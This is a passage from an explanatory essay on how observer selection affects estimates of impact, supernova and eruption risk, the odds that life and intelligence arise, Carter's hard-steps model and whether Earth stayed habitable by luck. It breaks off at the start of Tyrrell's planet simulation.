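But an asteroid only about a kilometre wide can make a 20-kilometre crater, and such an impact would probably not have wiped out our ancestors. If larger, fatal impacts were missing from the Earth's record, the Earth should have a smaller share of very large craters than the Moon. Mazrouei and colleagues found that craters of different sizes occur in very similar proportions on both. With only 38 Earth craters in the comparison, though, a shortage of the very largest would be hard to detect.

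Erosion and observer selection could each explain a scarcity of old craters, but erosion would also remove features that never threatened anyone. Kimberlite pipes, the remains of small, violent eruptions from deep in the mantle, can serve as a control. They are typically 1 to 2 kilometres deep, and our existence doesn't depend on how many there were. Mazrouei and colleagues found that pipes and craters older than about 650 million years are both scarce. Around that time, in the *Snowball Earth* glaciations, ice covered much of the planet and probably scraped kilometres of rock off the continents. Erosion can therefore explain the scarcity of older craters without observer selection. The two large exceptions, Sudbury and Vredefort, were deep enough to survive the ice.

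Some catastrophes have disappeared from Earth's record in this way. In *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets*, Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2026) trace the cluster of lunar craters that Terada and colleagues found to the breakup of an asteroid at least 100 kilometres wide. They calculate that its fragments would have hit the Earth as well, including about five objects wider than 5 kilometres. The largest would have been about 8 kilometres wide, close to the size of the object that made Chicxulub. No known crater on Earth dates from the shower. Life survived it, and Bottke and colleagues speculate that it may have helped complex cells to diversify.

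Good preservation can also make impact rates look higher than they were. Earth has about ten times as many known craters from 470 to 440 million years ago as from comparable periods since. Bottke and colleagues link these craters to another asteroid breakup, which is well supported by fossil meteorites and dust in rocks of the right age. Lagain and colleagues accept the dust evidence but think the crater spike reflects better preservation, because many of the craters formed in shallow tropical seas, where sediment soon buried and protected them. The Moon and Mars show no matching spike.

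Comparing the Earth's impact record with the Moon's has one limitation that better dating could not remove. A breakup in the asteroid belt sends fragments to both, so a shower severe enough to end life on Earth would also have left craters on the Moon, and we would not be here to count them. The Moon's craters are therefore independent evidence about single impacts, but less so about showers.

### The largest impacts

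The clearest example of an event we could not find in our recent past is the impact of an object 100 kilometres wide. Such an impact would leave a basin more than 1,000 kilometres across, and neither the Moon nor Mars has a basin that size younger than about 3.8 billion years.

This limits how often objects of this size hit the Earth. In the simulations that Bottke and colleagues used, Mars takes about one hit for every seven on the Earth, and they assume one for every twenty for the Moon. Together, the Moon and Mars therefore take about a fifth as many hits as the Earth. If such objects hit the Earth every 245 million years on average, we would expect 15 or 16 hits on the Earth in 3.8 billion years and three on the Moon or Mars, and the chance of none on the Moon or Mars would be 5 percent. The true interval is therefore probably longer, and the risk in a given century is probably below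 1 in 2.4 million.

The limit is rough because the simulations followed fragments about a kilometre across, and larger objects may travel differently. It is also loose because the Moon and Mars are small targets. But it does not depend on our survival, except that a single shower of objects could hit Earth as well as the Moon or Mars.

### Asteroids that are still in orbit

Counting asteroids gives the present impact rate directly, without assuming that the past resembles the present. In 1998, NASA set a goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids, those whose orbits bring them within about 45 million kilometres of Earth's, that are wider than a kilometre. Telescope surveys had passed 90 percent by about 2011. They have now found close to 900, which astronomers think is about 95 percent of the total, and none of them is on course to hit us in the next century.

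There are about 1,000 near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide. Each has, on average, roughly a 1 in 500 million chance per year of hitting the Earth, so we should expect one impact about every 500,000 years. Earth's craters, extrapolated to its whole surface, imply one impact every 650,000 to 780,000 years that leaves a crater at least 20 kilometres wide. The two estimates agree well, given the uncertainty about how large a crater a one-kilometre asteroid makes. If Earth's record were missing most impacts of this size, telescopes would have found several thousand of these asteroids.

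Only a handful of near-Earth asteroids are wider than 10 kilometres. If four such objects each hit Earth on average once every 500 million years, there would be one impact every 125 million years, which is consistent with the Chicxulub impact 66 million years ago. The largest, Ganymed, is about 35 kilometres wide and does not currently cross Earth's orbit. No near-Earth asteroid is close to 100 kilometres wide, so the danger from these asteroids over the next century is far smaller than the limit inferred from old basins.

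We can use much smaller impacts to check whether the Moon's long-term rate still holds. Images taken by the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter between 2009 and 2015 showed about one new 50-metre-wide crater forming each year. According to *Probing the Moon from Future Asteroid Impacts* (2025), this matches the standard model built from lunar crater counts.

Surveys are less useful for comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers often discover only a few months or years before they pass the Sun. Surveys would also miss any of the dark objects that Ćirković and colleagues thought faintly possible. Both kinds of object would have made craters on the Moon, though, and the lunar craters do not suggest that Earth's record has missed many impacts. A large hidden rate of impacts is therefore very unlikely for objects a few kilometres wide. The surveys and the old basins imply that any risk from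 objects big enough to sterilise the planet is very small.

### Exploding stars

Astronomers estimate that the Milky Way has about two supernovae a century by counting explosions in similar galaxies, where the rate cannot depend on whether anyone survived on Earth. A supernova would probably have to be within about 30 light-years to seriously harm life on Earth. If supernovae were spread evenly through a disc 65,000 light-years across and 650 thick, one would happen that close to us about once in a billion years.

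The present danger is smaller still, because the closest star system that seems likely ever to produce a supernova, IK Pegasi, is about 150 light-years away. Even if observers tend to evolve in quiet parts of a galaxy, we can still judge our own risk correctly from the nearby stars. Trammell made the same argument about calm planets.

The rate of dangerous gamma-ray bursts is harder to estimate. These bursts are narrow jets of radiation from collapsing or colliding stars, and one could do damage from thousands of light-years away if it pointed at us. Satellites detect about one burst a day from across the visible universe. To turn that into a rate for the Earth, astronomers must estimate how wide the jets are and how rare the strongest bursts are in galaxies as rich in heavy elements as ours. Estimates vary widely, but even the high ones allow only about one dangerous burst every few hundred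 million years. Our survival does not contribute to this uncertainty. If dangerous bursts were frequent enough to matter within a few centuries, satellites would detect far more bursts than they do.

### Eruptions

Nobody has a rate for supervolcanoes measured where our survival makes no difference. Bottke and colleagues used crater counts to estimate the ages of Martian calderas, the basins that form when an emptied volcano collapses. The ages cluster around 800 million years ago and within the last 300 million years. Impacts on the Moon also seem to have increased in those periods, so impacts may have set off some of the eruptions. But a rate for Mars would not apply to the Earth, because many of our giant eruptions, including Toba, happen above places where one plate of crust sinks beneath another, and Mars has no such plates.

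The best substitute is the record of eruptions too small to threaten our species, much as Wald used the toughest part of the plane as a yardstick. Survivorship bias doesn't affect this record, so it gives a fair sample of how often such eruptions occur. Evidence that people came through Toba with little trouble extends this reasoning to some of the largest eruptions in the recent record.

Geologists have to estimate the rate of worse eruptions by extending the curve from smaller ones. This works only if the same processes produce both, and some of the worst eruptions may not follow the curve. The eruptions that coincide with mass extinctions were mostly floods of lava lasting hundreds of thousands of years, not single explosions like Toba. Fossils of other mammals put an upper limit on how often eruptions have killed many species while sparing some. But eruptions that would have killed nearly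 all mammals, including our ancestors, could be much more frequent than the record shows, and no measurement from outside the Earth rules that out.

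## What the dates in life's history say about life elsewhere

Nobody has found life that began anywhere except on Earth, so researchers mostly have to use dates from Earth's past to judge how readily life begins and how often it produces observers. The planet had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and some disputed traces of life are 4.1 billion years old. Observers able to date those rocks appeared only at the end of this history. They may also have appeared near the end of the time available, because the Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth unfit for complex life in roughly a billion years.

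Observer selection weakens the evidence that the dates seem to give that life begins easily and that intelligence is slow to follow. Suppose evolution always needs 3.5 billion years to get from the first cells to people who study fossils, and a planet like ours stays suitable for life for 5.3 billion. Every species that studies the history of life on its planet will then find that life began there within the first 1.8 billion years, even if life begins on only one such planet in a trillion. Similarly, because intelligence must evolve while the planet is still suitable, observers will always find that it took less than 5.3 billion years on their planet, even if it would normally take trillions.

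### How much an early start is worth

Life on Earth seems to have started well before any such deadline, and that is some evidence that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much. They treat the origin of life as a chance event with a constant rate λ (lambda) per billion years, starting when the planet becomes habitable. Let a be the time by which life had appeared, and b the latest time at which it could have begun and still left room for observers to evolve. Given that life began before b, the chance that it began before a is

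(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

If λ is large, this chance is close to 1. If λ is very small, life almost never begins, but when it does, it is equally likely to begin at any time before the deadline, so the chance is a/b. An early start therefore favours a high rate over a very low one by a factor of b/a.

| Assumptions | Time life took to appear (a) | Deadline (b) | Odds for a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
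| Hypothetical instant start | 10 million years | 3 billion years | 300 to 1 |
| Optimistic | 200 million years | 3 billion years | 15 to 1 |
| Conservative | 800 million years | 900 million years | 1.1 to 1 |

No direct evidence supports an instant start to life. In the conservative case, life must start early, either because evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years or because a young planet has the right chemistry only briefly.

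The odds never rise above b/a, however low the rate. Rates of one origin per thousand planets and one per 10²⁰ planets fit Earth's history equally well. The right conclusion therefore depends on the *prior*, meaning how probable we thought each rate was before looking at the dates.

Spiegel and Turner tried three priors with the optimistic dates, for rates of up to 1,000 per billion years. If every rate is equally probable, we start out 99.9 percent sure that life begins more than once per billion years, and the dates hardly change that. If every average waiting time up to a trillion years is equally probable, we start out 99.9 percent sure of the opposite and stay more than 99 percent sure. They preferred a prior that gives equal probability to each factor of ten, from 0.001 per billion years to 1,000. The dates then lower the chance that the rate is below one per billion years from 50 percent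 to about 12 percent. But if the range extends down to 10⁻²² per billion years, which would mean that life begins about once in the observable universe, the formula gives a chance of nearly 40 percent.

Lineweaver, whose planet ages Tegmark and Bostrom used, wrote a 2002 paper with Davis arguing that the chance of life starting was probably above 13 percent. Spiegel and Turner found that this confidence came almost entirely from an unstated prior that treated every value of that chance as equally likely. Brewer (2008) had already concluded in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that life's early start is some evidence that life is common, but does not rule out life having started only once in the universe.

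### Why older traces of life raise the odds

Spiegel and Turner had to pick a minimum time for evolution to produce observers. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats that time as unknown too. Intelligence becomes another chance event, which can happen only after life has begun, and both must happen before the planet's time runs out. If T is the length of the habitable period and t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life, the odds that life normally begins quickly rather than very slowly are at least

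T / 2t

Kipping takes T to be 5.3 billion years, from the oceans of 4.4 billion years ago to the collapse of plant life 0.9 billion years from now.

The formula combines evidence for a fast origin of life with weaker evidence for a slow one. Suppose intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and life on Earth had begun by 4.2 billion years ago, 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. If life is also very slow to begin, then on planets where observers appear 4.4 billion years after the oceans form, life is equally likely to have started at any point in that time. The chance that it started in the first 0.2 billion years is about 1 in 22, whereas a fast origin would make this almost certain. But observers tend to appear later on a planet that needs two slow events than on a planet that needs only one. Our late arrival therefore favours a slow origin by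 1.66 to 1, which reduces the odds in favour of a fast origin from 22 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

If intelligence evolves more quickly, life could easily have begun later than it did and still left enough time for it, so the odds for a fast origin are even higher. The formula therefore gives a minimum.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Time since the first oceans | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
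|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopic fossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 939 million years | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites (layered mounds built by microbes), Greenland | 3.7 | 700 million years | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon inside a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 304 million years | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 204 million years | 13 to 1 |

The odds rise as the evidence gets older because t, the time life took to appear, is in the denominator. Moving the first sign of life from 3.7 to 4.2 billion years ago increases its age by only 14 percent but cuts t by more than two thirds.

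The last two rows are the least secure. The carbon in the zircon is unusually rich in the lighter form that living things tend to absorb, but researchers dispute whether life was responsible. The figure of 4.2 billion years comes from a 2024 study that compared genes duplicated before the last common ancestor lived and used fossils to calibrate their rate of change. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used this date to get odds above 10 to 1, which statisticians often call strong evidence. The calculation is less firm than the title suggests, because the date has a 95 percent range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion years, and at 4.09 the odds are only about 8 to 1.

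Changing the other dates matters less. If plants last another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9, the odds rise to 15 to 1. Even if an unknown civilisation had lived on Earth 535 million years ago, when animals were first becoming abundant, the odds would be at least 10 to 1. If life began on Mars and reached Earth on a meteorite, and plants last another 0.9 billion years, the odds would be about 9 to 1.

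Kipping describes these results as independent of the prior, but only the ratio is. The conclusion still depends on the prior. Someone who thought a very slow origin 100 times as probable as a fast one should still favour the slow origin by about 8 to 1 after seeing the 4.2-billion-year date. There are many more ways for the rate to be extremely low than moderately low, and nobody has a theory of life's origin that determines how much weight to give the extremely low rates. Kipping also points out that a fast origin on planets like Earth would not make life common if few planets are like Earth. The 2020 analysis gives odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were repeated.

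Researchers disagreed for years about the formula, partly over whether to divide by the chance that life begins before today or the chance that it begins at some point in the planet's habitable period. Brewer and colleagues show that both versions are correct but count different facts as evidence. Brewer's 2008 version takes today's date as given, while Kipping's, in simplified form, also counts that date as evidence. If life began exactly 0.5 billion years after the Earth formed and the habitable period lasts 10 billion years, the evidence favors the best-fitting rate at which life begins over a tiny one by 3.3 to 1 in Brewer's version and 7.4 to 1 in Kipping's.

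Brewer and colleagues then add the fact that anyone exists, which counts only against rates so low that life would probably not have appeared on any planet. Very low rates are still possible. If our past light cone contains 10¹⁸ habitable Earths, as Lapi and colleagues estimated, one origin for every 10¹⁸ planets would be enough.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total and that humans appeared after nearly 5 billion. The Sun's lifetime depends on its supply of hydrogen, and the time evolution took to produce humans depends on biology, so there seems to be no reason for these times to agree within a factor of two.

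Carter reasoned that if intelligence normally evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a far younger Earth. If it normally took about as long as the Sun lasts, the match between the two times would be a coincidence. But if it normally takes far longer, almost every planet runs out of time, and on the few where intelligence does evolve, it will have taken a large part of the time available. Carter thought this last case was the best explanation and concluded that intelligent life like us is very rare.

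He suggested that a few stages of our evolution were *hard steps*, each essential to our existence and each with an expected waiting time much longer than the habitable period. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order within a period of length T. The chance that a hard step happens in a short stretch of time is proportional to the length of the stretch, so the chance that all n have happened by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On planets that finish in time, the probability that the last step has happened by time t is therefore

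(t/T)ⁿ

On average, the last step then happens at nT/(n + 1), which is T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

We can get the same result by dropping n points at random on a line of length T and numbering them from left to right. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length. The hard steps therefore tend to be evenly spaced, with step r falling on average at rT/(n + 1).

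On planets that complete every hard step, the difficulty of each step has almost no effect on its average date. Suppose that a planet has 6 billion years and needs two steps, one of which normally takes 100 billion years and the other 100 trillion. Only about two such planets in a million will complete both. On those planets, the steps happen after 2 billion and 4 billion years on average, whether the harder step comes first or second. The fossil record can therefore suggest that a step was hard, but it can't show whether the step was merely unlikely or close to impossible.

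Carter first estimated that there were one or two hard steps, because he thought the Earth had about 5 billion habitable years left. Later climate models reduced that time to about 1 billion years, so Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised the number of steps to between four and eight. The steps he proposed were the origin of life, bacteria that make oxygen, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation. He argued that six steps fitted best if the first happened on Mars, which he thought very plausible, and five if our whole evolution took place on Earth.

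The present date is weak evidence about the number of steps. The last column in the table below compares how probable our arrival 4.4 billion years into a 5.3-billion-year period would be for each number of steps.

| Hard steps | Average gap left if T is 10 billion years | Average gap left if T is 5.3 billion years | Fit to our date, compared with one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 billion | 2.7 billion | 1.0 |
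| 2 | 3.3 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 billion | 0.9 billion | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 billion | 0.8 billion | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.8 billion | 0.4 billion | 1.6 |

Five or six steps fit best, but only 2.4 times as well as a single step. The dates of the intermediate steps ought to help, since they should be roughly evenly spread. Five popular candidates are on average 0.84 billion years apart, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The gaps between random points on a line would typically vary about twice as much, so the candidates are spaced more regularly than the model requires, and people chose them after seeing the dates.

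### From dates to probabilities

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead chose up to four steps (the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and estimated how hard each one was. They assumed that each step's expected waiting time lay between about ten minutes, the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide, and 10¹⁹ years, and gave each factor of ten in that range equal probability.

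In one version with three steps, life appears 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei 1.8 billion years ago and intelligence now. The prior gives a 27 percent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence. Taking the dates into account lowers that probability to 0.2 percent. It also lowers the probability that the chance is better than 1 in a trillion from 51 to 6 percent.

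The dates in life's history rule out fast steps. If cells with nuclei normally took ten million years to evolve, a wait of 2 billion years would be almost impossible. Expected waits of a trillion years and of 10¹⁹ years fit the dates equally well, because observers exist only where the step happened in time. Most of the remaining probability therefore goes to very long waits, which make up most of the range of possible expected waits.

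The upper limit of that range is the weak point. With three steps, lowering it to about 6 billion years would leave an even chance that a planet like Earth has better than 1 in 10 odds of producing intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call such limits unreasonably strict. They compare the origin of life to a search through combinations. A protein of 300 units can take more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, and it folds within seconds only because evolution has selected sequences that fold well. Before life began, there was no such selection. This is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but it does not show that life needed one particular combination rather than any of a great many.

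Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also leave our own existence out of the evidence. They show that extremely slow steps become very improbable under the self-indication assumption, but they do not adopt it.

Red dwarfs are small stars that can shine for a trillion years, about 200 times as long as the Earth will stay suitable for us. If a planet needs two hard steps to produce beings like us, 200 times as much time multiplies its chances by 200², or 40,000. With four steps, it multiplies them by 1.6 billion. We would then expect to live near a red dwarf. Since we don't, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes planets there at least 10,000 times less suitable. Brewer and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that red dwarfs probably do not host the great majority of life. They argue that red dwarfs could still host about as much life as stars like the Sun, and that much of it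 might be yet to come.

### Steps that had to wait for oxygen

Carter said it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers several. The best documented is the lack of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. People cannot live permanently where there is less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's level, and the air did not reliably pass that mark until around 400 million years ago. Fire needs still more. By this reckoning, the Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 percent of its history, and humans could have evolved soon after conditions allowed it.

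Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. When all living things with a certain feature descend from a single ancestor, biologists often infer that the step that produced it was improbable. But this evidence comes only from lines that survived. Mills and colleagues cite a 1983 estimate that life could have begun at least ten times and left only one line of descendants. Inferring a single origin from a single surviving line is therefore open to survivorship bias, like judging where bombers were hit from the holes in those that returned.

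The chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that captures sunlight, descends from a free-living bacterium that moved into a larger cell more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately acquired a similar partner about 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of three *Paulinella* species with this partner, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

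A step may also happen only once because the first success prevents a second. New forms of life today would probably be eaten or outcompeted, and oxygen would destroy the chemicals they needed. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder", a phrase from earlier researchers. If this is what happened, a step that occurred only once could still have been easy.

These points remove much of the support for hard steps, but they do not show that the steps were easy, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model. Carter had anticipated the argument about oxygen. Living things produced most of the oxygen, so its slow rise may have resulted from a hard step instead of an external delay. If the delay was external, the period suitable for large animals would be only about 2 billion years long, with roughly half still to come, and one or two hard steps would still fit within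 it.

Mills and colleagues reply that once bacteria were making oxygen, the rise in oxygen may have been only a matter of time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels rose, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared. The later steps then look much faster. Even so, the analysis still put more than 60 percent probability on the chance of intelligence being less than one in a trillion, partly because of the same very high upper limit on waiting times.

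The environmental explanation does not fully account for Carter's coincidence, because it does not explain why oxygen should take about as long to build up as the Sun takes to overheat the planet. This match is less surprising than Carter's original one, since changes in a planet's crust and mantle commonly take billions of years. Mills and colleagues add that oxygen might rise much faster on other planets, in which case the Earth was slow. It could also rise too late or never. A planet also has to stay habitable throughout, and the Earth may have needed luck to do so.

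The debate has changed little in 2026. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes both positions, Carter's improbable steps and the alternative that environmental windows opened one after another.

### Evidence that could settle it

We would learn more about how readily life begins from finding a second, independent origin of life than from any improvement in the dates. We could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, but our existence did not require life to begin twice on Earth, or to begin on Mars as well. Spiegel and Turner calculate the effect of finding that life arose separately on Mars. By their formula, the chance that the rate is below one per billion years would fall from 12 percent to about 1 percent. Extending the range of possible rates down to 10⁻²² would no longer change the answer, because extremely low rates make a second origin next to impossible.

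Life found elsewhere would count as a second origin only if it began separately from life on Earth. If it were related to ours, it would show only that microbes can travel between planets. Meteorites carry rock from Mars to Earth, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars will be related to ours.

Dates could settle whether a step in evolution is hard only if they were extreme. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that a very slow origin of life could be ruled out only if life appeared within about 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. Even finding cells with nuclei from 3 billion years ago, more than a billion years earlier than the present evidence, would not show that they evolve easily. Laboratory work could help more. If chemists found an easy route from simple molecules to a living cell, or biologists found one from bacteria to cells with nuclei, there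 would be little reason left to think that step is hard, however old the fossils are.

Telescopes that analyse the atmospheres of distant planets could test several steps at once, and the results would not depend on whether life on Earth had survived.

| What astronomers find on rocky planets with liquid water | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Gases from living things are rare | The origin of life is a hard step |
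| Gases from microbes are common, but oxygen is rare | Making oxygen, or building it up in the air, is a hard step |
| Oxygen is common on older planets | Neither life nor oxygen was a hard step |
| Signs of technology are also common on older planets | There are no hard steps on the way to a civilisation like ours |

Mills and colleagues expect that astronomers will be able to use observatories to tell these possibilities apart in the near future. To do so, astronomers will have to be sure that a gas comes from life and not from rocks or sunlight, and they will need to observe many planets of different ages.

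Finding life elsewhere could also be bad news for humanity. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable planet to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy, and argued that at least one must be extremely unlikely, since we see no such civilisation. He called this obstacle the *Great Filter*. If the early steps turn out to be easy, the obstacle is more likely to lie between our present stage and the colonisation of other stars. For example, civilisations like ours may usually destroy themselves. Finding ancient life on Mars would therefore raise the estimated existential risk for anyone who accepts the argument. But the filter could also be something harmless to us, such as the difficulty of living around other stars. Mills and colleagues also note that astronomers have searched too little of the galaxy for the lack of any sign of other civilisations to be puzzling.

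## Whether Earth stayed habitable by luck

Carter's hard steps could happen only because Earth stayed habitable while life evolved. It has been habitable for three or four billion years, apparently with liquid water somewhere on the surface throughout. This is hard to explain because the Sun now heats Earth about 30 percent more strongly than it did when Earth formed. If nothing else had changed, either the early Earth would have frozen over or the oceans would be boiling now.

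The climate could also have become uninhabitable much faster than the Sun brightened. *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (Tyrrell 2020) cites a 1990s calculation of how an imbalance between the carbon entering and leaving the air and oceans would affect the climate. If losses stayed 25 percent above gains, the oceans would freeze within a few million years. If gains stayed 25 percent above losses, the oceans would boil away within a few tens of millions of years. Neighbouring planets have ended up in such states. Venus averages more than 460°C, and Mars, which probably once had liquid water, averages less than −50°C.

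Scientists explain Earth's unbroken record of habitability in two ways. Most think that stabilising *feedbacks* hold the climate steady. A change in temperature triggers a stabilising feedback, which then reduces the change, while a destabilising feedback makes it larger. The other explanation is that climates wander, and most planets sooner or later become too hot or too cold. We live on one that did not because nobody could live on the others. If so, Earth's record is a case of survivorship bias. Coy, Kite and Graham (2025), in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, call it an open question whether this bias has made the best-known feedback look more important than it is.

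### How the weathering of rock steadies the climate

That feedback works through carbon dioxide. Without greenhouse gases, the Earth's surface would average about −18°C. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and the slow dissolving of silicate rock, the most common kind of rock, removes it.

Rain absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes a weak acid, which dissolves the rock. In simplified form:

CaSiO₃ + H₂O + 2CO₂ → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + SiO₂

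Rivers carry the dissolved calcium and bicarbonate to the sea, where they form calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone:

Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ → CaCO₃ + H₂O + CO₂

Two molecules of carbon dioxide leave the air in the first reaction and one returns in the second, so one ends up in stone. Some of that stone sinks into the mantle where plates of crust collide. Heat there releases the carbon dioxide, and volcanoes return it to the air.

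In a warmer climate, rock dissolves faster and more rain falls on it, so carbon dioxide leaves the air more quickly and the climate cools. In a colder climate, weathering slows while volcanoes keep erupting, so carbon dioxide builds up again. As the Sun brightened, the same process would have lowered carbon dioxide levels and offset some of the extra heat.

How well this works depends on how strongly weathering responds to temperature. In the original model, which Walker, Hays and Kasting published in 1981, weathering increases by about 15 percent for each degree of warming. A 2023 estimate based on laboratory data puts the present figure at about 3 percent. If volcanoes began to emit 25 percent more carbon dioxide, weathering would have to rise by 25 percent to restore the balance. That would take about 1.6 degrees of warming at the 1981 figure and about 7 degrees at the 2023 figure.

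The feedback also needs fresh rock, because rain eventually washes the useful minerals out of old soil. Coy and colleagues simulated Earth-like planets without life, whose continents drift at random. When continents collide, they raise mountains, and erosion exposes new rock.

| Conditions in the simulation | Planets that stayed habitable |
|---|---|
| Only collisions supply fresh rock | 16% |
| Soils also keep a minimum of fresh minerals, for example from dust or glaciers | 95% |
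| The same, with a brightening Sun and declining volcanic activity | 32% |
| The same, with weathering of the sea floor that speeds up in warmer water | 97% |

So the same kind of planet is either unlikely or nearly certain to stay habitable, depending on what happens in the rock under the oceans. Coy and colleagues took their sea-floor formula from earlier work, and they say it is unclear how it behaves when carbon dioxide is very high or very low. The formula also leaves out the gradual loss of useful minerals from the sea floor.

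### Global glaciations

Ice reflects sunlight, so a growing ice sheet cools the planet and helps more ice form. If ice spreads far enough from the poles, this destabilising feedback outweighs the others and the whole planet freezes. Glacial deposits that formed near the equator suggest that this happened, or nearly happened, in at least two periods, one more than two billion years ago and the other between about 720 and 635 million years ago. According to *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026), even the present Earth could exist in three states: as it is now, frozen, or with nearly all its water as steam.

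The weathering feedback probably ended these glaciations. Ice covered the rock and cut off the rain, so weathering almost stopped. Volcanoes kept adding carbon dioxide until the greenhouse effect was strong enough to melt the ice. But the feedback had not prevented the freeze, and carbon dioxide takes millions of years to build up.

Life survived, though perhaps narrowly. Algae that needed sunlight lived through the later glaciations, so some places at the surface must have stayed habitable. Microbes could also have survived in rocks or around hot springs on the sea floor, so a frozen Earth threatened the ancestors of animals more than it threatened life as a whole. Tyrrell takes the glaciations as support for the role of chance, but they also support the feedback, since Earth recovered every time.

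Our own existence makes the recoveries less impressive, because nobody would be here to describe a planet that stayed frozen. The size of this effect depends on whether Thomas or the believers in the anthropic shadow are right. If there were three such freezes and we may count our survival as evidence, the three recoveries favour a 90 percent chance of recovering from each freeze over a 50 percent chance by nearly 6 to 1. They favour neither if we must take our survival as given.

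### Life as the regulator

In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the *Gaia hypothesis*, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth habitable. Lovelock and Andrew Watson illustrated it in 1983 with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where black and white daisies grow. When it is cold, black daisies spread because they absorb more sunlight, and this warms the planet. When it is hot, white daisies spread because they reflect more sunlight, and this cools it. The temperature therefore stays within limits without any purpose or planning.

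Daisyworld works because the colour that helps each daisy also helps the planet. Lenton, Daines and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Gaia, call this a special case in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*. Natural selection cannot have produced a well-regulated planet the way it produced eyes, since planets do not have offspring. Tyrrell rejects the Gaia hypothesis, partly because living things caused some of the shocks to the climate. He attributes severe glaciations to the first oxygen-producing microbes and, much later, to the spread of forests.

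Lenton and colleagues describe two processes that do not require planets to reproduce. In *sequential selection*, new forms of life upset the climate, many species die out, and the survivors start again in a new combination. This repeats until a combination happens to be stable and lasts. A global glaciation could be one of the upsets. In *selection by survival*, a group of things that vary but cannot reproduce becomes more durable because the fragile ones disappear.

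In the same way, the directory of surviving funds came to consist mostly of strong funds, although no fund in it had improved. Lenton and colleagues add that a biosphere that lasts longer also has more time to acquire further stabilising traits. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, similarly argue that a planet with life tends to pass through a series of stable states that become better regulated over time. *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (2024) applies selection by survival to a population of planets with life and simulates how outside shocks, such as impacts, affect an ecosystem over geological time.

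In 2016 Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver proposed the *Gaian bottleneck*, which combines the Gaia hypothesis with luck. In their view, life often begins but usually dies out early, because it seldom evolves fast enough to regulate greenhouse gases before its planet overheats or freezes. The few biospheres that survive this early stage can last for billions of years. Some simulated planets in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (2018) behave this way.

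The bottleneck hypothesis assumes that a planet needs life to stay habitable. Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested that in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* by simulating the Earth's core, mantle, crust and climate for 4.5 billion years without life. The simulated planet kept its oceans. It matched 17 of 19 measured properties of the preindustrial Earth within the uncertainties and came close on the other two, which concern ocean chemistry. The match in temperature is weak evidence, because Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues adjusted the clouds to obtain it, which left an unrealistic cloud cover of 8 percent. They also assumed that a lifeless ocean would hold as much calcium carbonate as it can dissolve, which they say is uncertain. The result still makes it harder to argue that Earth needed life to stay habitable, but one simulated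 history can't show how often lifeless planets would become uninhabitable.

### Tyrrell's 100,000 planets

Tyrrell simulated a large number of planets to find out how often they would fail. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* he recalls a meeting, mostly of Earth scientists, where he was "shot down" for suggesting that chance might have been involved. His simulation does not model the Earth or any known process. Each planet has only a surface temperature, T, which changes at the rate

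dT/dt = f(T) + φt

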